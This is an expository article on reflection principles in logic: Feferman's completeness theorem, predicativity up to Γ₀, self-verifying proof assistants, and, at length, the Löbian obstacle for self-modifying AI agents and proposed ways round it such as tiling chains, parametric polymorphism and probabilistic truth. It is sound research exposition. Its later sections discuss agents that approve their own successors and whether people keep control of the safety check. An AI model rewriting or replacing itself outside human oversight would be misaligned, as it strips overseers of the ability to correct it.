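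No single program works for all Π₁ statements. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that such a program would yield a consistent formal theory that proves every true Π₁ statement, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that his method reaches every truth of arithmetic. With the local schema, it misses some truths, such as Goodstein's theorem. But in 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that the conjecture holds for the uniform schema, where every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in some version of some stage.

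Feferman's proof is difficult, and Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler ones. One of them goes as follows.

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, a program can compute an ordering L that has no infinite descent if and only if φ is true. The items of L are the nodes of a tree that lists attempts to refute φ, and an infinite path through the tree would be a successful refutation. The theory ACA₀ proves that φ is equivalent to "L has no infinite descent".
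2. Repeating the uniform schema along L, and then once more, gives a theory that proves induction along L for every formula of arithmetic.
3. ACA₀ with the axiom "L has no infinite descent" proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with induction along L. It proves φ, so the theory in step 2 proves φ too.

Step 2 uses Löb's theorem. Let I be the claim that the theory at each stage proves induction up to every earlier stage. Suppose PA proves I, and take a stage b and an earlier stage c. PA then proves that the theory at stage c proves induction up to each d below c. The theory at stage b contains the uniform schema for stage c, so it can combine these cases to prove induction up to c. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if PA proves I, then I is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.

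As in Turing's theorem, the catch is that L is a legitimate series of stages only if it has no infinite descent, and knowing that it has none amounts to knowing that φ is true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that Feferman himself stressed how little the theorem contributes to knowledge.

Feferman showed that stages below ω^(ω^(ω + 1)) are enough. Pakhomov and colleagues found much smaller bounds, which depend on how many times the quantifiers in a sentence alternate. An ordering of length ω^n + 1 suffices for any true sentence that begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating quantifiers. For example, a truth of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, A(x, y, z)" needs only length ω + 1. The bound is close to the best possible, because for each positive n some true sentence with 2n alternating quantifiers has no proof along any ordering of length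 ω^n or less. With the more restrictive notations that Feferman used, the bound rises to ω^(n + 1) + 1, which for n = 0 is Turing's ω + 1.

Every arithmetical truth therefore has a proof at some stage below ω^ω, so the number of steps does not measure how hard a truth is to establish. The number becomes informative with natural notations, such as sums of powers of ω. With these, PA+1 proves induction up to ε₀, PA+2 proves induction up to ε₁, and so on.

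### Moving only to stages already justified

Kreisel proposed a rule that excludes the trick. A reasoner may move to a new stage only after she has proved, at a stage she has already reached, that the new stage's ordering has no infinite descent. Logicians call a series built this way *autonomous*. The claim that an ordering has no infinite descent is about all sets of numbers, so the theories are formulated in second-order arithmetic.

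The reasoner can get from 1 to ε₀. She can then reach the value at 0 of function number ε₀ in the list of functions that defines Γ₀. She can repeat this step, each time using the ordinal she has just reached as the number of the next function. These ordinals approach Γ₀, but Feferman proved that no finite chain of permitted moves reaches Γ₀ itself. Schütte found the same limit independently. This is why Γ₀ counts as the limit of predicative mathematics.

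If this is right, a predicativist must do without some well-known mathematics. Kruskal's theorem states that in every infinite list of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one. Rathjen reports that around 1979 Diana Schmidt derived from it that Γ₀ has no infinite descent. He also reports that she wrote that she knew of no application in proof theory. Together with the work of Feferman and Schütte, her result implies that predicative mathematics cannot prove Kruskal's theorem.

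Weaver (2005), in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, objects that no rational reasoner could have this limit. If we can show that a reasoner would accept every ordinal below Γ₀, she should be able to see this too. The argument from one ordinal in the series to the next is essentially the same every time, so anyone who accepts ordinary induction should conclude that all these ordinals are legitimate, and therefore that Γ₀ is.

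In terms of theories, she is supposed to follow the rule that once she has proved a stage legitimate, she accepts what the theory at that stage proves. But she is not supposed to accept the general statement "if a stage is legitimate, then whatever its theory proves is true", which would take her to Γ₀. Kreisel's explanation was that the general statement involves the concept of predicative proof, which is not itself predicative. Weaver replies that every use of the rule involves the same concept. On Weaver's reading, another of Kreisel's answers is that the reasoner cannot survey the whole series because the later proofs use sets that do not yet exist at the earlier stages. Weaver points out that this would stop her before stage ω, since to get there she must see that all the finite stages exist without constructing them one by one.

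He also doubts that the rule is predicative. A proof that a stage is legitimate gives her induction for *sets*, but to conclude that the theory at that stage proves only truths, she needs induction for a *property* of stages that no formula of second-order arithmetic expresses.

A formal theory can obey the rule without proving the general statement. For example, a sound T proves φ whenever it proves □φ, but does not prove □φ → φ in general. Γ₀ is therefore the correct limit of Kreisel's rule. Weaver's objection is about a person who follows the rule because she thinks it is reliable. The objection is hard to answer because her reason for using the rule is also a reason to accept the general statement. Weaver allows exceptions, such as a finitist who cannot consider an infinite collection of statements as a whole.

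The objection does not lead to a better limit, though, because adding the general statement produces another formal theory that has its own limit and is open to the same objection. Weaver argues that predicative reasoning reaches at least a larger ordinal, the small Veblen ordinal. In his later *Predicative well-ordering* (2018), he expects predicative reasoning to stop short of the still larger Bachmann–Howard ordinal and adds that its exact limit may not be well defined.

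### Proof assistants that check themselves

Programmers meet the first step of the series when they try to use a proof assistant to verify itself. Each of the systems below has a *kernel*, a small program that checks every proof, and an error in it could let a false theorem through. A proof that the kernel accepts only correct proofs, and that correct proofs never lead to a contradiction, would show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot prove both claims unless it is inconsistent.

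In 2006, John Harrison used his proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel has about 400 lines of code, to prove two theorems about the consistency of its own logic. HOL Light proves that its logic, minus the axiom that an infinite collection exists, is consistent. With an added axiom that provides a much larger infinite collection, it proves the full logic consistent. Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel rather than the running code, and the model left out the rules for introducing definitions. A later group used another proof assistant, HOL4, to verify a version of HOL Light down to the machine code, again assuming that a suitable universe of sets exists.

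In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a verified checker for Rocq, formerly called Coq. They noted that developers had found about one critical error a year in the existing kernel. Proofs in Rocq are programs, and the team took as an axiom that every well-formed program finishes evaluating. This axiom implies that Rocq contains no proof of a contradiction, so Rocq cannot prove the axiom itself. Using it, they proved in Rocq that their checker, which covers most of the language, accepts only what the rules allow.

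Mario Carneiro has written a proof checker for Lean in Lean itself. When he described it in 2024, it could check Lean's main mathematical library and was 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. The proof of its correctness had only begun. He had shown earlier, on paper, that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with certain very large infinite sets is consistent.

These proofs protect against programming errors, which are the more common danger. They give no independent reason to trust the logic, because an inconsistent logic would also prove its own checker correct. A faulty kernel might accept a faulty proof about itself, so it helps to check the proof with a second, independently written program.

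## What is the Löbian obstacle for self-modifying agents?

A programmer can verify a proof assistant from outside, using a stronger theory than the assistant's own, but a program that rewrites itself may have nobody outside to do this. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI, a Californian institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, studied how such a program could decide whether a rewrite is safe. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, treats a rewrite as a special case of building a new agent, in which the new agent takes over the old one's hardware. An agent *tiles* if its decision rule approves building successors with the same rule and goal, so that the design repeats like tiles.

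MIRI cared about this because people may build a generally intelligent system that goes on to build smarter ones, rather than building a superintelligent system directly, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Whether the last system is safe then depends on how well the first one reasoned.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

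The agent in the 2013 model reasons in a formal theory T that can describe its environment as well as numbers. It has a goal G. If do(b) is the sentence stating that an agent carries out the action b, its rule is:

Do b only if T proves do(b) → G.

Such an agent can consist of two parts. One part suggests actions and proofs, by any method, and the other checks the proofs and blocks every action that lacks a valid one. If T is sound, a bad suggestion may waste time but cannot lead to a bad action. The agent is a *satisficer*, meaning it takes any action it has proved good enough and does not look for the best one.

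Now suppose that one possible action is to build a successor with the same theory, goal and rule. The parent needs a proof in T that building it achieves G. There is an obvious argument:

- The successor will do only what it has proved to achieve G.
- Whatever it proves is true.
- So whatever it does will achieve G.

The argument also covers later generations. If the successor builds a third agent, that is one of its actions, so it must first prove that building the third agent achieves G. The parent does not have to reason about the third agent.

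### The step that fails

The parent cannot carry out this argument in T.

1. By examining the successor's code, the parent proves that, for every action b, the successor does b only if T proves do(b) → G.
2. We assume that the parent can also prove that the successor will do something.
3. The parent therefore proves that if it builds the successor, the successor will do some b for which □(do(b) → G) holds.
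4. To conclude that G will be achieved, the parent has to get from □(do(b) → G) to do(b) → G.
5. This step is an instance of the reflection schema for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance only if it proves do(b) → G itself.

So unless the parent can work out in advance what the successor will do, it can approve the successor only after proving that *every* action open to the successor achieves the goal. But any successor would then be acceptable, even one that acts at random. This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent may know that the successor uses the same axioms, and it would accept any of the successor's proofs after checking it line by line, but it cannot accept them in advance.

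The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. In S4 and S5, two standard logics of knowledge, □φ means that an agent knows φ, and □φ → φ is an axiom because only truths can be known. KD45, a logic of belief, has the weaker axiom ¬□⊥, which rules out believing a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that these logics satisfy the three derivability conditions. If their language allows self-referential sentences like the one in Löb's proof, Löb's theorem applies and makes them inconsistent. Game theorists and philosophers usually leave such sentences out, which keeps their models consistent but unable to represent an agent that reasons freely about its own beliefs.

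### The two registers

For example, suppose two registers must hold numbers whose sum is 8 and product is 12. The correct numbers earn $20, wrong ones cost $1,000, and leaving the registers empty earns nothing. An agent may act if it proves the result will be $20 or $0.

The solution is 2 and 6. Suppose the parent leaves the puzzle to a successor that writes a pair x, y only if it finds a proof in T that x + y = 8 and x · y = 12. Anyone who trusts T can see that this successor will never lose $1,000. The parent can prove several of the facts involved:

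| Statement | Can the parent prove it? |
|---|---|
| The successor writes a pair only if T proves that the pair is correct. | Yes, from the successor's code |
| 2 and 6 are correct. | Yes, by calculation |
| 3 and 5 are wrong, because 3 · 5 = 15. | Yes, by calculation |
| T does not prove that 3 and 5 are correct. | No |

The last statement implies that T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove the statement. The general argument for the successor's safety needs this statement and a similar one for every other wrong pair, so the parent cannot use that argument to rule out that the successor will find a proof of 3 · 5 = 12, write 3 and 5, and lose $1,000.

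The parent could instead simulate the successor step by step and see that it writes 2 and 6, but then the parent would have solved the puzzle itself and wouldn't need a successor.

An agent that reasons in PA could also give its successor a weaker theory. Checking sums and products takes very little arithmetic, and PA can prove that a theory with just that much never proves a false sum or product.

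### Each successor is weaker than its parent

This second way out works in general, but only for a limited number of generations. A parent that reasons in T+1 has the reflection schema for T among its axioms, so it can take step 4 for a successor that reasons in T. That successor cannot approve another agent that reasons in T. A parent that reasons in T+5 can approve a successor that reasons in T+4, which can approve one that reasons in T+3, and so on down to T, which has no added reflection schemas left.

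Starting with a stronger theory only delays this. A parent that reasons in T+ω has to choose T+n for its successor, for some finite n. If it chooses n = 1,000,000, the chain reaches T after a million more generations. A chain that starts at any later stage also ends, because the stage's ordinal decreases with each generation and ordinals cannot decrease forever.

This is also a real loss of ability, because the successor cannot prove some truths that its parent could. PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem and PA does not, so a parent that reasons in PA+1 can know that a certain program always halts, while its successor in PA cannot, even if it has faster hardware and better search methods.

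### Three repairs that fail

The 2013 paper discusses several tempting ways to avoid this loss. Let safe(x) mean that the action x achieves the goal.

One idea is to let an action count as acceptable if it is safe *or* if T proves that it is acceptable:

OK(x) ↔ (safe(x) or □OK(x)).

The diagonal lemma provides such a formula. T proves □OK(x) → OK(x) directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves OK(x) for every x. The agent would then approve writing 3 and 5 in the registers, even though the definition was meant to make every chain of "T proves that it is acceptable" end in a proof of safety. OK(x) behaves like Henkin's sentence, which is provable because it is equivalent to its own provability.

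Another idea is to use an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where each Tₙ consists of PA and the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in T₀ could then approve a successor that reasons in T₁, and no theory would have to contain its own reflection schema. Unfortunately, this fails. Raising every index in a T₀-proof of 0 = 1 by one gives a T₁-proof of 0 = 1, and T₀ can prove this. T₀ also has the axiom that if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

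An agent might instead accept an action if T proves that it is safe, or proves that T proves this, or so on for any finite number of layers. If T is sound, any of these implies that the action is safe. Suppose the successor follows this rule and the parent wants to approve it. The parent knows that whenever the successor acts, T proves "for some k, there is a proof of safety with k layers", but it needs to conclude that such a proof really exists for some k. A theory can prove that a number with a certain property exists when there is none, and T cannot prove that this never happens in T.

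*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the smallest case of this failure. An agent that accepts A, □A, □□A and so on as reasons to act may prove "A or □A" without proving either part. The agent's rule then does not permit the action, even though either part would justify it.

### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could do more than create a chain of successors. Their paper describes four things that a reasonable self-modifying agent should be able to do, and the Löbian obstacle hinders each of them.

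- **Indefinite tiling.** There should be no limit on the number of generations, and no agent in the chain should have to reason in a theory below some fixed strength.
- **Coherent quantified belief.** If the agent proves that for every n it can prove A(n), it should be able to conclude that A(n) holds for every n.
- **Reflective trust.** If the agent proves that it could prove A, it should be able to rely on A without writing out the proof. The proof that a proof exists may be short while the proof itself is far too long to produce.
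- **Naturalistic trust.** If the agent meets another reasoner that uses the same theory, such as an assistant it has built to search for proofs, it should be able to rely on the assistant's results.

Weaver proved that no consistent formal theory T containing PA satisfies the second requirement as it stands. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". The simple selector described earlier works for every formal theory containing PA, so T proves that, for every n, T proves A(n). If T could conclude from this that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove Con(T).

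Reflective and naturalistic trust are easier to achieve, and Weaver achieves both by changing the agent's rule so that a proof of □A permits any action that a proof of A would permit. An agent that knows its assistant has proved A can then act at once.

This does not help the agent build a successor that acts on its own. An assistant reports one theorem at a time, and the agent decides what to do with each. To let a successor act, the agent has to accept in advance every judgement the successor will ever make. Weaver suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only supplies theorems. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some of its code from change, which makes the trust problem easier by limiting what the program may become.

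### Reasoning about a smarter successor

Simulation was enough in the register example, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ruled it out as a general solution. If a parent can predict everything its successor will do, it already knows what the successor knows, so the successor is not smarter in any useful sense. They called this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict beings smarter than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein later introduced the name *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its actions.

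*Vingean reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to expect strong moves aimed at winning.

In the formal model, the parent follows the Vingean principle by mentioning the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. It can examine the part of the successor that checks proofs and prove that *for every* action b, the successor does b only with a valid proof. It must not depend on a statement about a specific action, such as "the successor will write 2 and 6".

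Soares and Fallenstein contrast a drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Existing verification methods could show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has far more ways to act, many of which nobody has thought of, so people can't check them one by one. An argument for trusting it would have to be about how it reasons.

The usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected value, does not help here. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the theory assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will choose rationally, it can already work out what that self will choose. This is one reason MIRI's researchers used formal proofs, which let an agent know a general fact about a successor without knowing everything that follows from it. However,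 *Embedded Agency* notes that results of this kind apply only to limited decision rules, such as satisficing.

### Why not require a proof for every modification?

A natural objection is that the agent could accept only changes to its code that come with a proof of safety. No program can verify all other programs, but the agent chooses its own modifications, so it can choose ones that are easy to verify, as engineers do when they design software for verification. It would reject some safe changes because it could not prove them safe, but this seems a minor loss.

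Proposals for agents that must prove a change is good before making it are common. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) recalls the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code once its proof searcher finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and in language models makes the idea timely again. If every change a system makes to itself must come with a proof, people can prove things about the system even though it keeps changing.

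The agent in the 2013 model requires a proof for every modification. The obstacle appears when a modification produces an agent that will itself act on proofs. Requiring proofs reassures us because we assume that if there is a proof that a change is safe, then it is safe. That assumption is the reflection schema, which the agent cannot use for its own theory. The obstacle therefore does not arise because some safe changes lack proofs, or because it is impossible to verify every program.

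The objection is right about many useful changes. Suppose the agent wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one. It can prove that both routines give the same results, so the new program will make the same decisions as the old one. The 2013 rule still blocks the change, because it requires a proof that the new program achieves the goal, and the agent cannot prove this even about its present self. A rule that required only equivalent behaviour would allow the change, but it would not allow a successor that makes better decisions than its parent.

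Whether the obstacle arises also depends on who gives the proof. People who trust T can use T+1 to prove that a system is safe if each of its actions needs a T-proof of safety, and this argument covers all later versions that keep the same check. Amin's proposal avoids the obstacle as long as people provide this argument, but runs into it when the system itself has to justify the check or approve a replacement. The obstacle is therefore much less worrying to someone who expects people to keep control of the check than to someone who expects the thousandth version to use methods that nobody understands.

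T can certify a successor whose behaviour it can calculate, or one that reasons in a sufficiently weak theory, but it cannot certify a successor by the general argument that whatever T proves is true. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates this result by treating it as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

Programmers can build a program that modifies itself without proving anything about it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not say that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building advanced AI, and they did not offer their agent as a design for a real one. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs because they knew of no better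 formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

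## What ways round the obstacle have been found, and what does each cost?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes two constructions in which agents can keep approving successors without falling below a fixed logical strength. Weaver called both clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he considered probably unavoidable. Later work has mostly used probabilities instead of proofs.

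### An endless chain of theories

A chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each Tₙ consists of PA and the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, as we saw. Herreshoff repaired it by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n and PA can verify each case by calculation, but even ZFC cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for each sentence φ, the axiom

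ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

Tₙ proves ψ(n), so it proves the whole reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in T₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₂, and so on. Every theory in the chain contains PA.

Löb's theorem does not apply, because no theory in the chain has the reflection schema for itself. The chain is consistent if ZFC is. By Gödel's second theorem, we can then add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC without causing a contradiction. In this extended theory, some number m codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, so ψ(m) is false and the axioms that Tₘ adds to PA hold trivially. All of Tₘ's axioms are therefore true, which makes the axioms of Tₘ₋₁ true, and so on back to T₀. Since the extended theory proves that T₀'s axioms are true, T₀ is consistent.

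The drawback is that every theory in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let Uₙ be Tₙ plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent.

1. Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. Otherwise Tₙ₊₁ would prove that ZFC is inconsistent, and by reflection ZFC would be inconsistent, contrary to the added axiom.
2. Let V be PA plus "ZFC is consistent" and "some Uₙ is consistent". V can carry out step 1, because the consistency of ZFC gives ψ(n) for every n. V therefore proves that some consistent Uₙ proves all of V's axioms, and so that V itself is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, V is inconsistent.
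3. By step 1, each Uₙ proves all of V's axioms, so each Uₙ is inconsistent too. Hence Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

An agent can still rely on many of its conclusions. Suppose Tₙ proved a false statement "for every x, A(x)", where a calculation can check A. ZFC could then prove the counterexample by calculation, and ZFC with the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" would be contradictory, but it is not. So if Tₙ proves that no later agent will ever cause a certain kind of harm that a calculation can detect, none will. But Tₙ can be wrong about what will eventually happen. For example, T₀ proves that a program searching ZFC for a contradiction will halt, so an agent that needed the result might wait forever.

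### The procrastination paradox

The same trouble arises in every infinite series of theories that extend PA and in which each theory proves the next one sound. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, records a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that all such theories have only *nonstandard* models, which contain infinite "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. So none of these theories can be true of the ordinary numbers alone.

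Suppose a series of agents has to press a button once, at any time. Agent n presses it unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will.

1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so in the second case a later agent really will press it.
3. In both cases some agent after n presses the button. Tₙ proves this, so agent n leaves the button alone.

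This holds for every n, so nobody ever presses the button. Tₙ therefore proved something false about the later agents and is unsound. The statement is true in a nonstandard model, where an agent presses the button at an infinite step.

The paradox affects only goals that the agents can put off indefinitely. With a deadline, such as step 100, it disappears, because agent 100 cannot pass the task on. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that naive designs in one formal model fail, either because the agent can put off an important task forever or because it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

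### Safety for κ steps

Fallenstein's construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single theory for all generations. The theory T_κ is PA with a new symbol κ, which stands for some natural number that no axiom specifies. For each sentence φ it has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ⁻),

where □φ means that T_κ itself proves φ, and φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if φ is "the next κ steps are safe", then φ⁻ is "the next κ − 1 steps are safe".

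Induction shows that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for:

- If κ is 0, each new axiom is true because its condition κ > 0 is false.
- Suppose the axioms are true when κ is k. Then everything T_κ proves is true when κ is k. If κ is k + 1, the new axioms state exactly this, so they are true as well.

The agent's rule is to do an action b only if T_κ proves that the next κ steps after b are safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that will follow the same rule and take over after one step. The parent knows that the successor will act only if T_κ proves that its action makes the next κ steps safe. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can conclude that the κ − 1 steps after the first are safe. It checks the first step directly, which gives κ safe steps in all. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor uses the same theory and rule, so it can approve a third agent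 in the same way.

T_κ escapes Löb's theorem because it has only a weakened form of its own reflection schema. If φ does not mention κ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ". T_κ therefore proves that κ > 0 implies its own consistency, but it cannot prove that κ > 0. If we made κ > 0 an axiom of T_κ, the theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

This construction does not make the agent prove anything false, and it gives a stronger guarantee than the agent can prove. Since T_κ's theorems are true for every value of κ, an action that the agent approves is safe for every finite number of steps. We can see this from outside the system by the induction above.

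This works only for goals that the agent can divide into steps, such as "no harm in the next κ steps". The agent cannot pursue "press the button at some time" in this form, so it avoids the procrastination paradox. Its reasoning is also odd, because it allows that its successor's theory may be inconsistent if κ is 0. It approves the successor anyway, because its goal covers only κ steps.

One attempt to remove the limit let κ stand for an ordinal, so that an agent could establish that the chain is endless by checking that κ is at least ω. It failed because the proof lowers κ by one at each generation, and ω has no immediate predecessor. The proof could only lower κ from ω to some finite number, after which the chain would end, as it does for an agent that starts with T+ω. Ordinals still have a smaller use, in a version Fallenstein formulated for goals such as "do this eventually, but you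 may wait a while before you choose a deadline".

### A version in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a reflection principle into the proof assistant HOL4. They distinguish *outer HOL*, the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems, from *inner HOL*, a description of that logic inside HOL4. Their tool lets the user pass from "inner HOL proves φ" to φ.

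The first half of the argument is a theorem from earlier work that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. The second half constructs a particular model in which φ means the same as it does outside. For the expression "the successor of x", for example, the tool proves that the value of the inner expression is the copy, inside the model, of the value of the outer one. It builds up this proof from the smallest parts of the expression, and it replays the user's definitions one at a time so that they also mean the same inside and outside.

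The model has to contain a copy of almost everything in outer HOL, so there must be a type, or collection of objects, large enough to hold it. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is one, and they reduce the assumption to the existence of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, a size of infinite set so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove that such a set exists. This assumption makes outer HOL stronger than inner HOL, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Outer HOL is related to inner HOL as T+1 is to T, and the drawback is the same. Inner HOL lacks the assumption, so it cannot use the principle in turn.

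For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, the two assumed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and used it to implement *model polymorphism*, a technique that allows reflective reasoning more than once. The drawback is a much stronger assumption about infinite sets, which most set theorists find plausible but nobody can prove from the usual axioms.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, Fallenstein thought that studying only the theory might give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's type variables, which let one theorem cover objects of every type. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to develop toy models of agents in HOL next.

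### Acting on assertible sentences

Weaver proposed leaving the theory's proofs alone and changing what the agent may act on. He added to arithmetic a predicate W, where W(φ) means that φ is *assertible*, or has a perfect rational justification. Its laws include:

- **Capture.** φ → W(φ).
- **Inference.** If φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ.
- **Generality.** If every instance A(0), A(1), A(2), … is assertible, so is "for every n, A(n)".

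Under a further axiom, all the other axioms are assertible. The logic is intuitionistic, so the law of excluded middle does not hold for sentences that contain W. Weaver leaves out the *release* law W(φ) → φ because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the law itself.

The resulting theory, S, proves by induction on the length of proofs that everything it proves is assertible. Because of the simple selector described earlier, S also proves that, for each n, it can prove "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". By the law of generality, S then proves that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver's agent may take any action based on W(φ) that it may take based on φ. So if S proves that it can prove every A(n), the agent may act as if it had proved the general statement, which meets the paper's requirement of coherent quantified belief in a practical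 sense. The agent may also act on "φ or □φ", since each half implies W(φ).

W satisfies the three derivability conditions, so Löb's argument applies to it. If S had the release law, it would prove every sentence. Weaver avoids this by having the agent's rule go from W(φ) to action, so the theory never has to derive φ from W(φ).

S cannot prove that falsehoods are not assertible, and in fact it refutes this. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬W(L).

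1. If L holds, capture gives W(L), but L is equivalent to ¬W(L). So S proves ¬L, and by capture W(¬L).
2. If W(L) also held, both L and ¬L would be assertible, and so would 0 = 1.
3. So if 0 = 1 is not assertible, neither is L. But then L holds, which contradicts step 1.

S therefore proves ¬¬W(0 = 1). Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, derives the same result in a newer system, which he proves consistent. He reads the result constructively as "we cannot rule out the possibility that ⊥ is assertible" and gives this as his reason for omitting release. Reasoning from outside S, however, we can say that if the arithmetic S starts from is sound, S never proves W(φ) for a false arithmetical sentence φ.

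To let a successor act on its own, Weaver added constants c₁, c₂, c₃, … with cᵢ = cᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent i acts only if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible cᵢ times, meaning with W applied cᵢ times. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 needs a proof with c₂ applications of W. Because whatever S proves is assertible, agent 1 can add one more W, which gives c₂ + 1 = c₁ applications, so it may build agent 2.

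Any one proof uses only finitely many of the equations for the constants, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those. For example, 3, 2, 1, 0 satisfy the first three. No ordinary numbers satisfy all the equations, because they would have to decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of c₁ as some very large unspecified number and admits that the system is nonstandard. The button agents would also wait forever under this rule. Each could prove that the next agent either presses the button or has a proof that makes a later press assertible c₂, c₃, … times over, and the rule would then let it leave the button unpressed.

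*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics that avoid the obstacle and presents them as defensible models of how people know and believe things. Any consistent logic that has the self-referential sentences of Löb's proof must give up either one of the derivability conditions or the axiom that rules out believing a contradiction.

### A probability in place of truth

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Löb's proof uses condition D2 twice, and D2 fails if believing a statement only means giving it a probability above 99%. In that case, φ → ψ and φ can each be just over 99% probable while ψ is only about 98% probable.

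Probabilities also soften Tarski's theorem. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz considered a language with a symbol P, where P(⌜φ⌝) stands for the probability of φ. Let p be an actual assignment of probabilities to the sentences of this language. It is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability and gives the axioms probability 1. They wanted an assignment that describes itself correctly:

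If a < p(φ) < b, then p is certain that a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, for all fractions a and b.

Let L be equivalent to "P(⌜L⌝) < 1/2". If p(L) were below 1/2, p would be certain of this, and so certain of L, and p(L) would be 1. If p(L) were above 1/2, p would be certain that L is false. So p(L) is exactly 1/2. The assignment p is then certain that P(⌜L⌝) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower margin around 1/2, but gives even odds on whether it lies below 1/2. There is no contradiction, because p is not required to be certain of the exact value.

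To show that such an assignment exists, we call q an *accurate report* on p if q gives probability 1 to every true statement about p of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b.

1. Every coherent p has a coherent accurate report. If we interpret P as p, the axioms and all these statements are true together, so they are consistent.
2. A mixture of two accurate reports on p is also an accurate report on p.
3. Suppose p₁, p₂, … approach p, and accurate reports on them q₁, q₂, … approach q. If a < p(φ) < b, the same inequalities hold for pᵢ from some point on. The qᵢ are certain of this from then on, and so q is certain of it too. Hence q is an accurate report on p.
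4. Kakutani's theorem generalizes Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to maps that assign a set of points to each point. By steps 1 to 3 it applies here, and it gives a p that is an accurate report on itself.

Step 3 depends on the strict inequalities. If p(φ) is exactly 1/2, the values that approach it may all be smaller, so the step would fail if an accurate report on p had to give probability 1 to "P(⌜φ⌝) = 1/2".

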